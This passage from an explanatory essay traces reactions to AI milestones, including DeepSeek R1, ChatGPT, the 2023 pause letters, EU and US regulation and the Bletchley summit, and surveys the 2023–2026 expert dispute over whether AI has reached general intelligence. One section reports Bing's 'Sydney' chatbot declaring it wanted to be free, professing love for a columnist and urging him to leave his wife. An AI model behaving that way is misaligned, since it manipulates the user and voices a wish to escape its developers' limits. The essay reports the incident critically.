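### Wake-up calls, bans and chips

On the evening of the fall, President Trump told Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries". He also welcomed the prospect of getting the same results for less money.

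Other governments treated the app as a security problem. On 30 January, Italy's data protection regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Texas banned the app from state government devices the next day, and Taiwan and Australia introduced bans for government users within about a week. Several South Korean ministries also blocked it. Officials' main objection, which would also have applied to a much less capable chatbot, was that DeepSeek stored users' data in China, where the authorities could demand it.

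AI prices were already falling before DeepSeek released R1, and they kept falling afterwards. An earlier DeepSeek model had set off a price war among Chinese companies in May 2024. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. On 31 January OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $4.40, and in June it cut the price of its larger o3 model by 80%. Competition from DeepSeek probably contributed to OpenAI's lower prices, but OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1 appeared.

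American export policy tightened and then loosened in 2025. In April the government began to require a licence for selling Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier restrictions, to China. In May it withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip sales to much of the world, and in July Nvidia said that officials had assured it of licences for the H20. Opponents of export controls said that DeepSeek's R1 proved China could do without the best chips. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained on H800s, which Nvidia had legally sold to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, and that DeepSeek's founder had himself complained about the shortage of chips.

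### What the audiences were reacting to

AlphaGo could play only Go, and R1 was a cheaper version of something OpenAI had already built. Specialists could have learned most of what mattered from DeepMind's announcement in January 2016 or DeepSeek's report in December 2024. The general public reacted weeks later, once it could watch a match or download an app. The delay was more reasonable for AlphaGo, because beating Lee Sedol was much harder than beating Fan Hui. People could learn nothing more about R1's abilities or cost from DeepSeek's place on a download chart.

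Investors reacted mainly to R1's cost, and governments to where DeepSeek was based. If an American start-up had released R1 at the same price, Nvidia's investors would have had the same reason to worry, but Australia would have had little reason to ban the app and Trump would probably not have called it a wake-up call. Similarly, if a Korean company had built an equally strong AlphaGo, newspapers in Seoul could have reported Lee Sedol's defeat as a national triumph.

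## ChatGPT and the policies of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". As with AlphaGo and DeepSeek R1, the public reacted to an advance that specialists already knew about, but with ChatGPT the delay was closer to a year than to a few weeks. Governments responded within months, but some of their best-known measures of 2023 began before ChatGPT existed.

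### The same model in a chat window

ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5, a family of language models that developers could already pay to use in their own programs. Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four people who worked on the chatbot. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder, said standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw ability between the models.

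What OpenAI had changed was mostly the model's manners. It trained ChatGPT in much the same way as InstructGPT, a model it had released in January 2022, but added examples of conversation. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. OpenAI then trains a second model to give each response a score, so that

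chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 73%. Finally, OpenAI adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher scores. This rewards whatever people like to read, which includes following instructions and asking for clarification but can also include sounding confident. The raters liked responses in which the model began by saying it was a language model, so ChatGPT often reminded users that it was a machine. GPT-4.5's persona in the later Turing test was meant to make it seem human.

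The chat window also let people who could not program test the model on subjects they knew, such as their own jobs. Because they chose the questions themselves, they had better evidence in one respect than the reporters in 1958, who saw a test that Rosenblatt had chosen. But most users tried only a few things, and many could not tell when a fluent answer was false.

Everyone else saw screenshots, which Schulman recalled filling his Twitter feed in the days after the release. A screenshot is weak evidence of what a system usually does, because people post the conversations that amaze or amuse them. If one conversation in a thousand is astonishing and people hold a million a day, they can share a thousand astonishing screenshots every day.

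Free access can't fully explain ChatGPT's spread, since Meta had released a public chatbot, BlenderBot, a few months earlier. It flopped, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, and Meta withdrew another model, Galactica, after three days. Some OpenAI employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. ChatGPT probably needed both the better training and the easy access, but Leike told Heaven that the team did not know why it had spread so widely.

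### How many people used it

The best-known figure from those months is an estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) attributes the estimate to the bank UBS, which used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. Similarweb put the January average at about 13 million unique visitors a day. Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, Similarweb's own account of the study, has a disclaimer that the company's data include "estimations and extrapolations".

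Turning a daily visitor count into a monthly one requires estimating how often the same people return. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days gives daily counts that add up to 403 million, which is about 100 million people if each came on four days, or about 50 million if each came on eight. Someone who used both a phone and a laptop might also be counted twice. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gives a UBS figure of 123 million and calls it "unique visitors" in one place and "active users" in another.

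In the article carried by the Khaleej Times, two people with knowledge of the figures gave a much lower number, more than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day. Neither they nor UBS explained the gap. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) called the 100 million an estimate in February, but by May the polling organisation Pew was repeating it as fact.

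Pew Research Center's own survey, *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023), is better evidence, at least for the United States. It found that 14% of adults, or roughly 36 million people, had tried ChatGPT by mid-March. The figure of 30 million users worldwide in early February therefore looks rather low, although many Americans may have tried it in the weeks between. Another 42% of adults had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT. Of those who had used it, 35% called it extremely or very useful, and about a quarter found it not very useful or not useful at all. Most American adults had therefore never used ChatGPT when it set off arguments about pausing AI later that month.

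### Sydney, GPT-4 and the open letters

In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, gave selected users a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked with it for about two hours. It called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it, and wrote that it wanted to be free, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The newspaper printed the conversation on 16 February, and the next day Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session.

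The Sydney conversation is flawed evidence of a mind for the same reason as Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA. Roose had asked the chatbot to describe its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality. The conversation was more informative about Microsoft, because it showed that one of the world's largest companies had released a product without knowing how it would behave in a long conversation.

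OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March. Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using an early version, so some people had been talking to the new model for weeks without knowing it was GPT-4. Unlike ChatGPT, GPT-4 was a real advance in measured ability. OpenAI reported that it scored in around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom tenth.

Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter is dated 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* says that Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, signed on 29 March. The online list eventually reached 31,810 signatures.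 In the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers stressed that they did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw existing products.

The signatories wrote that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", but did not claim that GPT-4 was AGI. They cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper by Microsoft researchers. The letter's evidence of GPT-4's capabilities therefore came from the companies it was meant to restrain.

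The letter also cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who publicly objected within days. They wanted regulation too, but thought that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from the harm companies were already doing. No leading laboratory announced a six-month pause.

The second appeal was a single sentence, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). No leader from Meta had signed. More than 350 people had signed in total, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk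 of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The statement committed the executives to very little, since it set no date and did not ask them to stop anything.

The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. That suspicion was reasonable for executives, because saying a product might end humanity makes it sound very capable. It fits Hinton and Bengio poorly, since Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers and Bengio ran an academic institute.

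The press release also claimed that the statement reflected "growing public sentiment", citing a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, though one poll can't show that a sentiment is growing.

### Italy acts first

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked Italian users. According to Liguori and Foco (2023) in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, the regulator objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on that data, and did not check users' ages. The regulator also treated ChatGPT's false statements about people as inaccurate processing of personal data.

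ChatGPT's fame clearly mattered to the Italian regulator's response. Liguori and Foco say that the regulator opened its urgent investigation after wide media coverage and a recent data breach. But the regulator needed no new law, because the European Union's privacy rules had applied since 2018. It had already used those rules against another chatbot, the companion app Replika, which it banned in February, according to The Verge's *Italian regulators order ChatGPT ban over alleged violation of data privacy laws*.

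Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the regulator's conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users to declare their age. It also had to pay for an information campaign on radio, television and the internet. None of these conditions would have made the model less capable. DW reported that ChatGPT was back in Italy by 28 April, with what the regulator called greater transparency.

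The Italian regulator did not fine OpenAI until November 2024, and the Court of Rome annulled the €15 million fine in March 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the rules. OpenAI had by then acquired an official European base in Ireland, so the case belonged to the Irish regulator.

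### Brussels, Washington and Bletchley

The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft classified systems by their use, so a program that ranked job applicants faced strict requirements and a spam filter faced almost none. A general-purpose model can do both jobs, which made it hard to classify. The member states had already noticed this problem when ChatGPT was released. The negotiating position they adopted six days later, on 6 December 2022, covered "general purpose AI", and the release was far too recent to have prompted that.

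ChatGPT made regulating general-purpose models urgent. By the end of April, EU negotiators were "scrambling" to update the draft AI Act, according to FIPA's news report *OpenAI ChatGPT back in Italy after meeting watchdog demands*. In June the European Parliament proposed duties for the companies that build such models, as well as for those that put them to a particular use. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules in November, partly to protect European start-ups. Under the deal reached in December, developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training data, and developers of the largest must also test for serious risks. Without ChatGPT, there would very likely still have been an AI Act, but with much thinner rules for these models.

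President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 also built on earlier work. Nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, Congress had passed legislation asking for a national framework for managing AI risks, and the White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022. The order's clearest addition was a requirement that developers tell the government when they trained very large models and share their safety test results.

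Neither Brussels nor Washington tried to define when a model became generally intelligent. They counted the arithmetic operations used in training it. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, like the perceptron's weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. The EU set its threshold for extra duties at 10^25, about 30 times as much, and Biden set his at 10^26, about 300 times as much. A developer can calculate the total before anybody has talked to the model, so an impressive conversation can't sway the result. But the total is only a rough guide to ability, and it would miss a very capable model that somebody had trained cheaply.

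President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. His party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal it, arguing that it hindered innovation, so R1 had nothing to do with the decision. Executive orders need no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and a new president can cancel it just as quickly.

Britain's measures were probably the most influenced by the events of 2023. In a 2021 strategy, its government said it took the long-term risk of AGI seriously, but it had no body to test advanced models and no plan for an international summit. In April 2023 it promised £100 million for a taskforce on such models. In early June, little more than a week after the extinction statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and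 China, signed a declaration on the risks of "frontier" AI. Like the thresholds, that term let the countries agree without deciding whether any system was AGI.

The taskforce became Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and the United States announced its own institute during the summit. Both continued after the mood changed in 2025, although Britain's was renamed the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

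### Did people get used to it?

In most years since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table combines the results from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* with the usage figures from Pew's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT*.

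| | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |

Pew did the 2022 survey in December, when ChatGPT was weeks old, and the 2023 survey at the start of August. Nearly all the rise came between them. Alec Tyson of Pew told TechNewsWorld that the 14-point rise in eight months was "a notable shift in public opinion". This is the best evidence that the public took notice of AI in 2023, though two surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of Sydney, the letters or the news coverage of all of them.

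Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* shows that concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. More people hearing about AI therefore doesn't fully explain the shift. Those who had heard a lot were less worried in both surveys, so if people had simply joined that group and adopted its earlier views, overall concern would have fallen slightly.

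Americans seem to have got used to ChatGPT as a product without becoming any happier about where AI was heading. As the last column of the table shows, use nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025, and concern stopped rising. But if familiarity were reassuring, concern should have fallen, and it was still 52% in June 2026. ChatGPT was also not yet an ordinary product for everyone. Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* found that 58% of adults under 30 had tried it by early 2025, but only 10% of those aged 65 and over.

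Although the total is flat, Pew Research Center (2026) reports that concern has fallen by nine points among Republicans since 2023 and risen among Democrats. The survey question is also not about AGI, so a person who expects AGI within a year might be delighted, while others might think ChatGPT quite stupid and still worry about privacy or a job.

Americans are also unusually worried. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, against a median of 34% across all the countries (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). In 15 of the countries, the most common answer was equal concern and excitement. People in most of these countries could use the same chatbots, so the systems' capabilities probably don't explain much of the difference.

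## The dispute among experts over claims of general intelligence, 2023 to 2026

Specialists have argued in print since March 2023 about whether AI systems are generally intelligent. Three publications provoked much of the argument: a long Microsoft paper on GPT-4, an essay later in 2023 by two well-known computer scientists, and a comment in Nature in February 2026.

### A paper about an unreleased model

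Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft Research tested an early version of GPT-4 before its public release. In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", they concluded that the model could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of AGI.

The researchers had to assume that GPT-4 had seen most existing benchmarks, or something like them, during training, so they invented tasks. They asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, and its code produced a crude but recognisable animal. They repeated the request over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings improved. They also deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, and it placed the horn on the head. In another test, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in three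 rows of three on the book and resting the laptop on top.

An invented task is better evidence of general intelligence than a published exam, because a narrower system is less likely to have been trained on it. But many of the tests consisted of one or two prompts, and Bubeck's team chose which to print and judged many of the answers themselves. They acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. They also reported that GPT-4 made arithmetic mistakes, planned ahead badly, and lacked long-term memory and continual learning, among other things.

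Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same model because OpenAI had trained the public GPT-4 further to make it safer. OpenAI also had not disclosed the training data, which even Bubeck's team had not seen in full. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, which cites the Microsoft paper, describes claims about AGI as central to the companies' pitch to investors.

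Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, so the suspicion was reasonable. But users of the public GPT-4 soon found that it could do much of what the paper described. The case for "sparks" of general intelligence depended on how far the model's answers went beyond its training data, which users could not find out.

### A world map from an untrained network

Some researchers looked for better evidence inside the models. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT studied Llama-2, a model whose internal numbers anyone could inspect. They gave the model the names of places and used a probe, a simple formula, to predict each place's latitude and longitude from those numbers. The predictions formed a recognisable world map, and many people on X took this as a sign that the model understood the world.

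Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, recovered a rough map from an untrained neural network. They mixed the coordinates of places in ten countries with random noise, added many columns of random numbers, and passed everything through a small network with random weights. They then fitted a probe to predict the coordinates from the result. For places left out of the fitting, the probe still predicted coordinates in roughly the right parts of the world, because the inputs already contained the location information and the network had not destroyed it.

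Altmeyer and colleagues' other demonstration used a language model that sorts central bankers' statements by whether they favour high or low interest rates. A probe on this model could predict inflation to some extent. They then gave the model sentences about birds, including one about the need to "avoid drifting into dovelation territory". The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about growing numbers of birds and lower inflation for sentences about shrinking numbers, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices.

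The experiments show that a system with no general intelligence can easily produce this kind of result, which makes the result very weak evidence of AGI. They do not show that language models lack understanding. Llama-2 had to extract its geography from text, which is harder than receiving blurred coordinates. The inflation probe had not been trained on sentences about birds, so the fault may lie with the probe rather than the model. Altmeyer and colleagues want the burden of proof to fall on anyone who claims AGI. They add that experts, who face pressure to publish and to seem competent, are as prone as anyone to see a mind in a pattern.

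### The argument from breadth

In October 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a bolder claim than Bubeck's team, writing in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models with ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. A month later Morris and colleagues cited both publications when they described AGI as a subject with near-term practical relevance.

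The essay's argument depends on the difference between tasks that engineers choose in advance and tasks that a user can describe. Deep Blue could only play chess, while a language model can discuss nearly any topic in dozens of languages, and some models also handle images and sound. Language models can attempt tasks their designers never considered. For example, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig invented the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. Given that definition, a model can look for examples, such as "give" and "take".

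They limited the claim to tasks that people can pose and answer in words and that have measurable results. They also conceded that models are often trained narrowly for exams and that fluent writing makes a system seem cleverer than it is. They thought people resisted the conclusion for four reasons: healthy doubts about tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep seeing humans as special, and worry about the economy. They may well be right about some critics' motives, but a critic who dislikes the economic consequences of AGI could still be correct that it has not arrived.

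Chen, Belkin and colleagues made a more careful version of the argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, 2026). Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, and his three co-authors' fields include machine learning, linguistics and the ethics of AI. Their standard for general intelligence requires both breadth and depth, meaning strong performance in each of several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. It does not require perfection or mastery of everything, which no person has achieved, or a humanlike way of thinking.

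In the University of California's account of the essay, Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think that the leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much less evidence.

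Much of the Nature essay answers standard objections. Philosophers soon challenged those answers in comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues | Reply from commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Models state falsehoods confidently | People have false memories and biases | A human expert can usually say where their knowledge runs out |
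| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely by text and synthesised speech | Hawking still had a body and acted on his own goals |
| Models act only when asked | So did the Oracle of Delphi | A general intelligence may need to form new goals in new situations |
| Models need far more data than children do | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year | Learning from very little may itself be a sign of intelligence |

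The chess answer works for a skill that somebody already has, but not for a task that nobody has met before, where a slow learner will do badly at first. Chollet's definition of intelligence is about such new tasks. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out a different weakness in the answer about bodies. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, so it is odd for them to call critics anthropocentric for asking about human tasks that involve movement.

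Chen and colleagues have a better reply to people who say that models lack a picture of the world. They say a system has such a picture if it can answer questions about what would happen if things were different, such as whether a glass would break if someone dropped it on a carpet. Researchers can check this by asking the system such questions, without the kind of probe that Altmeyer and colleagues criticised.

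*Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the essay's question than to its answer. If human-level intelligence consists of intertwined abilities, a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another, and no amount of evidence will answer the question with a plain yes or no.

### Whether good answers are enough

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues confuse success on benchmarks with general intelligence. They use the older meaning of general intelligence, from researchers such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A benchmark isolates one skill under controlled conditions, and companies can train their models to do well on it.

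Their best evidence comes from cases where a model gave the right answer for the wrong reason. In medical tests, models remained accurate after researchers removed information the models should have needed, yet small changes to the questions made their answers unstable. In another experiment, people and models often reached the same verdict on the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, but the models still gave confident classifications. Much of this difference would not have been visible from the final verdicts alone.

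Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that observers should look at the process behind an answer. They cite pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people and then did so with new photographs, though no one credited them with abstract thought. But researchers found the models' faults by changing the questions and observing the answers, which is still a test of behaviour. These examples support using harder and more varied tests more than they support giving up on behaviour as evidence.

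The other side could accept much of that. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject any rule that an AGI must work in a particular way, such as by manipulating symbols, but they say people should amend a test that turns out to be insufficient.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, which is weaker. It includes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is a forecast, and slow returns would not show that AI lacks general intelligence, because firms can take years to reorganise their work around a new tool. In the same article, the three critics also object to defining AGI in economic terms.

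The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, rejects defining intelligence by behaviour. He imagines an enormous table with a stored reply to every possible conversation, which would give excellent answers with no intelligence of its own. For conversations of 50 words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, the table would need up to 1,000^50, or 10^150, entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin knows that nobody could build the table and uses it to show that good answers and intelligence are different things. He succeeds, but the example is little help in judging real systems, since none of them can be such a table.

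His comparison with fruit is more useful. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learns that a nearby factory makes convincing wax apples, she should look harder, even though the apples in front of her still look the same. Likewise, it is not mere prejudice to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person if engineers trained the machine on a vast number of examples of what people say.

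### Ten abilities and ten tasks

Two attempts to make the question measurable involved Gary Marcus, who had dismissed the 2023 essay within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). He and 32 others wrote *A Definition of AGI*, including Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who led the work. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which kinds of test score tend to rise and fall together in people.

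Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. The authors scored two models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
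| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

To test storage, an assessor might ask a model what the two of them discussed yesterday, or whether it can remember an address from earlier in the day. Both models scored zero on storage. To test retrieval, an assessor might ask about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened. Both models earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency in retrieval, but none of the 4 for accuracy, because they often made things up.

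GPT-5's total doesn't necessarily mean that researchers were halfway to AGI, because all 30 points of improvement came from seven of the ten abilities, while the scores for storage, retrieval and speed stayed the same. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, did call it halfway, and expected ordinary research and engineering to cover most of the rest. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that an AI would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The remaining points could be much harder to gain than the first 57, or a single advance in memory could add many of them at once.

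The definition fixes ten abilities in advance. Aguilera Briones considers this a strength because a developer can't pick the abilities at which a system happens to excel, but he points out that a system could cover all ten and still cope badly with unfamiliar conditions. The result also depends on which abilities the definition includes. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities, and the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell.

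Adding up the points is another such choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a high score for one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that a system could score 90 without being able to form a single lasting memory, and they sensibly recommend publishing all ten scores. A stricter method is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so both would score zero overall, which would hide how much the later model had improved.

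In August 2026 the official page for *A Definition of AGI* still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the figure of 57 is for a model that was already a year old.

Marcus's other attempt was a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

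| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most able people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel; convert mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

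They allow some tailoring to each task, using about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide.

The pass mark of eight is harder to reach than it looks. A system that completed every task in the first two rows would score six and need two more from the last row. Even if one of those was converting proofs, the other would have to be a prizewinning book, screenplay or discovery, which hardly any human produces. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which seems right. Marcus would win if the system scored seven, but that score would be poor evidence against generality.

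Brundage offered odds of ten to one, staking $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds, a bettor needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, though that forecast is now far too old to be much of a guide to who will win. Both men will donate their own stakes whatever happens, and the winner will choose the charity.

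### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by raising the standard each time a machine meets it. AGI Friday's *Bulls vs Bears* makes this accusation against Marcus and expresses the wish that he would commit to "a line in the sand". Chen and colleagues make a milder version of the charge. They argue that the machines Turing imagined have arrived and that people resist accepting this because it threatens their standing.

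Sceptics make the same accusation in return. In the podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), the hosts called the 2023 essay's claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". Quattrociocchi and colleagues think some accounts weakened the definition of AGI as companies gained a commercial interest in announcing it.

Sceptics can also reply that the goal was always general intelligence, and that people overestimated how well early tests such as conversation, chess and professional exams measured it.

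That reply is more convincing from someone who names the next test before a machine passes it. Marcus does fairly well by that standard. He listed tasks in 2023 and 2024, and the bet uses those lists without the physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. If anything, that made the challenge easier for AI. People who claim that AGI has arrived should also say what would change their minds. Chen and colleagues have set out levels of evidence, but they consider any exact threshold arbitrary, so it is hard to say what result would count against their view.

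### Where the two sides part

Some people are confident of their verdict but can't explain it. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* says that current AIs are not AGI but adds "I don't know why", and notes that each of the usual explanations is debatable.

The two sides disagree least about breadth. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that models are fluent across many domains, and GPT-5 scored above zero on nine of the ten abilities in Hendrycks's definition. The two sides disagree more about how reliable a system must be. Chen and colleagues compare a model's errors with a person's, which is reasonable for a single question, but errors accumulate over a long task. If errors are independent and never corrected, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps correctly only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90%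 of the time.

This helps explain how a system can astonish people in a demonstration but disappoint them at work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years, but that the limit for 90% success would be more like hours or days. Both forecasts cover only work that software can easily check, and the author thought the 90% limit would depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

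The dispute over autonomy is mainly about definitions. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form independent goals but say intelligence doesn't require them to. Under OpenAI's charter, a system that only answered questions would not be AGI, however good its answers were. More experiments could show how long a system can work alone, but they would not settle whether intelligence should be defined to include that ability.

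The two sides are most likely to agree about learning after training, because people on both sides have described much the same limitation. Bubeck's team reported it in GPT-4. In August 2025, *'It's missing something'* (2025) quoted Sam Altman admitting that GPT-5 could not "continuously learn" after its launch. A year later, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* said that GPT-6 Astra could teach itself, but only within a single session.

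Developers can partly make up for this by letting a model reread long records of its earlier work. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion" and say it fails on work that builds up over weeks. If they are right, a system that did learn from experience would remove one of the sceptics' strongest objections.

Some people doubt that the gap matters. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great difficulty forming new memories. He argued that such a deficit does not mean a person lacks general intelligence. Such a patient can still reason about whatever is in front of her, though she could not hold most jobs. A machine with the same deficit would not meet OpenAI's definition, but Chen and colleagues could still call it generally intelligent.

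## Moltbook and other staged or mistaken demonstrations

On 28 January 2026 a website called Moltbook opened as a social network for AI agents, which people could watch but supposedly not join. Within days, its posts about machine consciousness and the end of humanity had convinced some prominent people that they were watching something momentous. But nobody could be sure that AI had written the posts, whereas experts who disagree about GPT-4 or GPT-5 at least accept that the model wrote the answers.

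### How Moltbook worked

Moltbook resembled the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had left all the coding to AI. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to the owner's files and programs. To register an agent, its owner posted a verification message on X.

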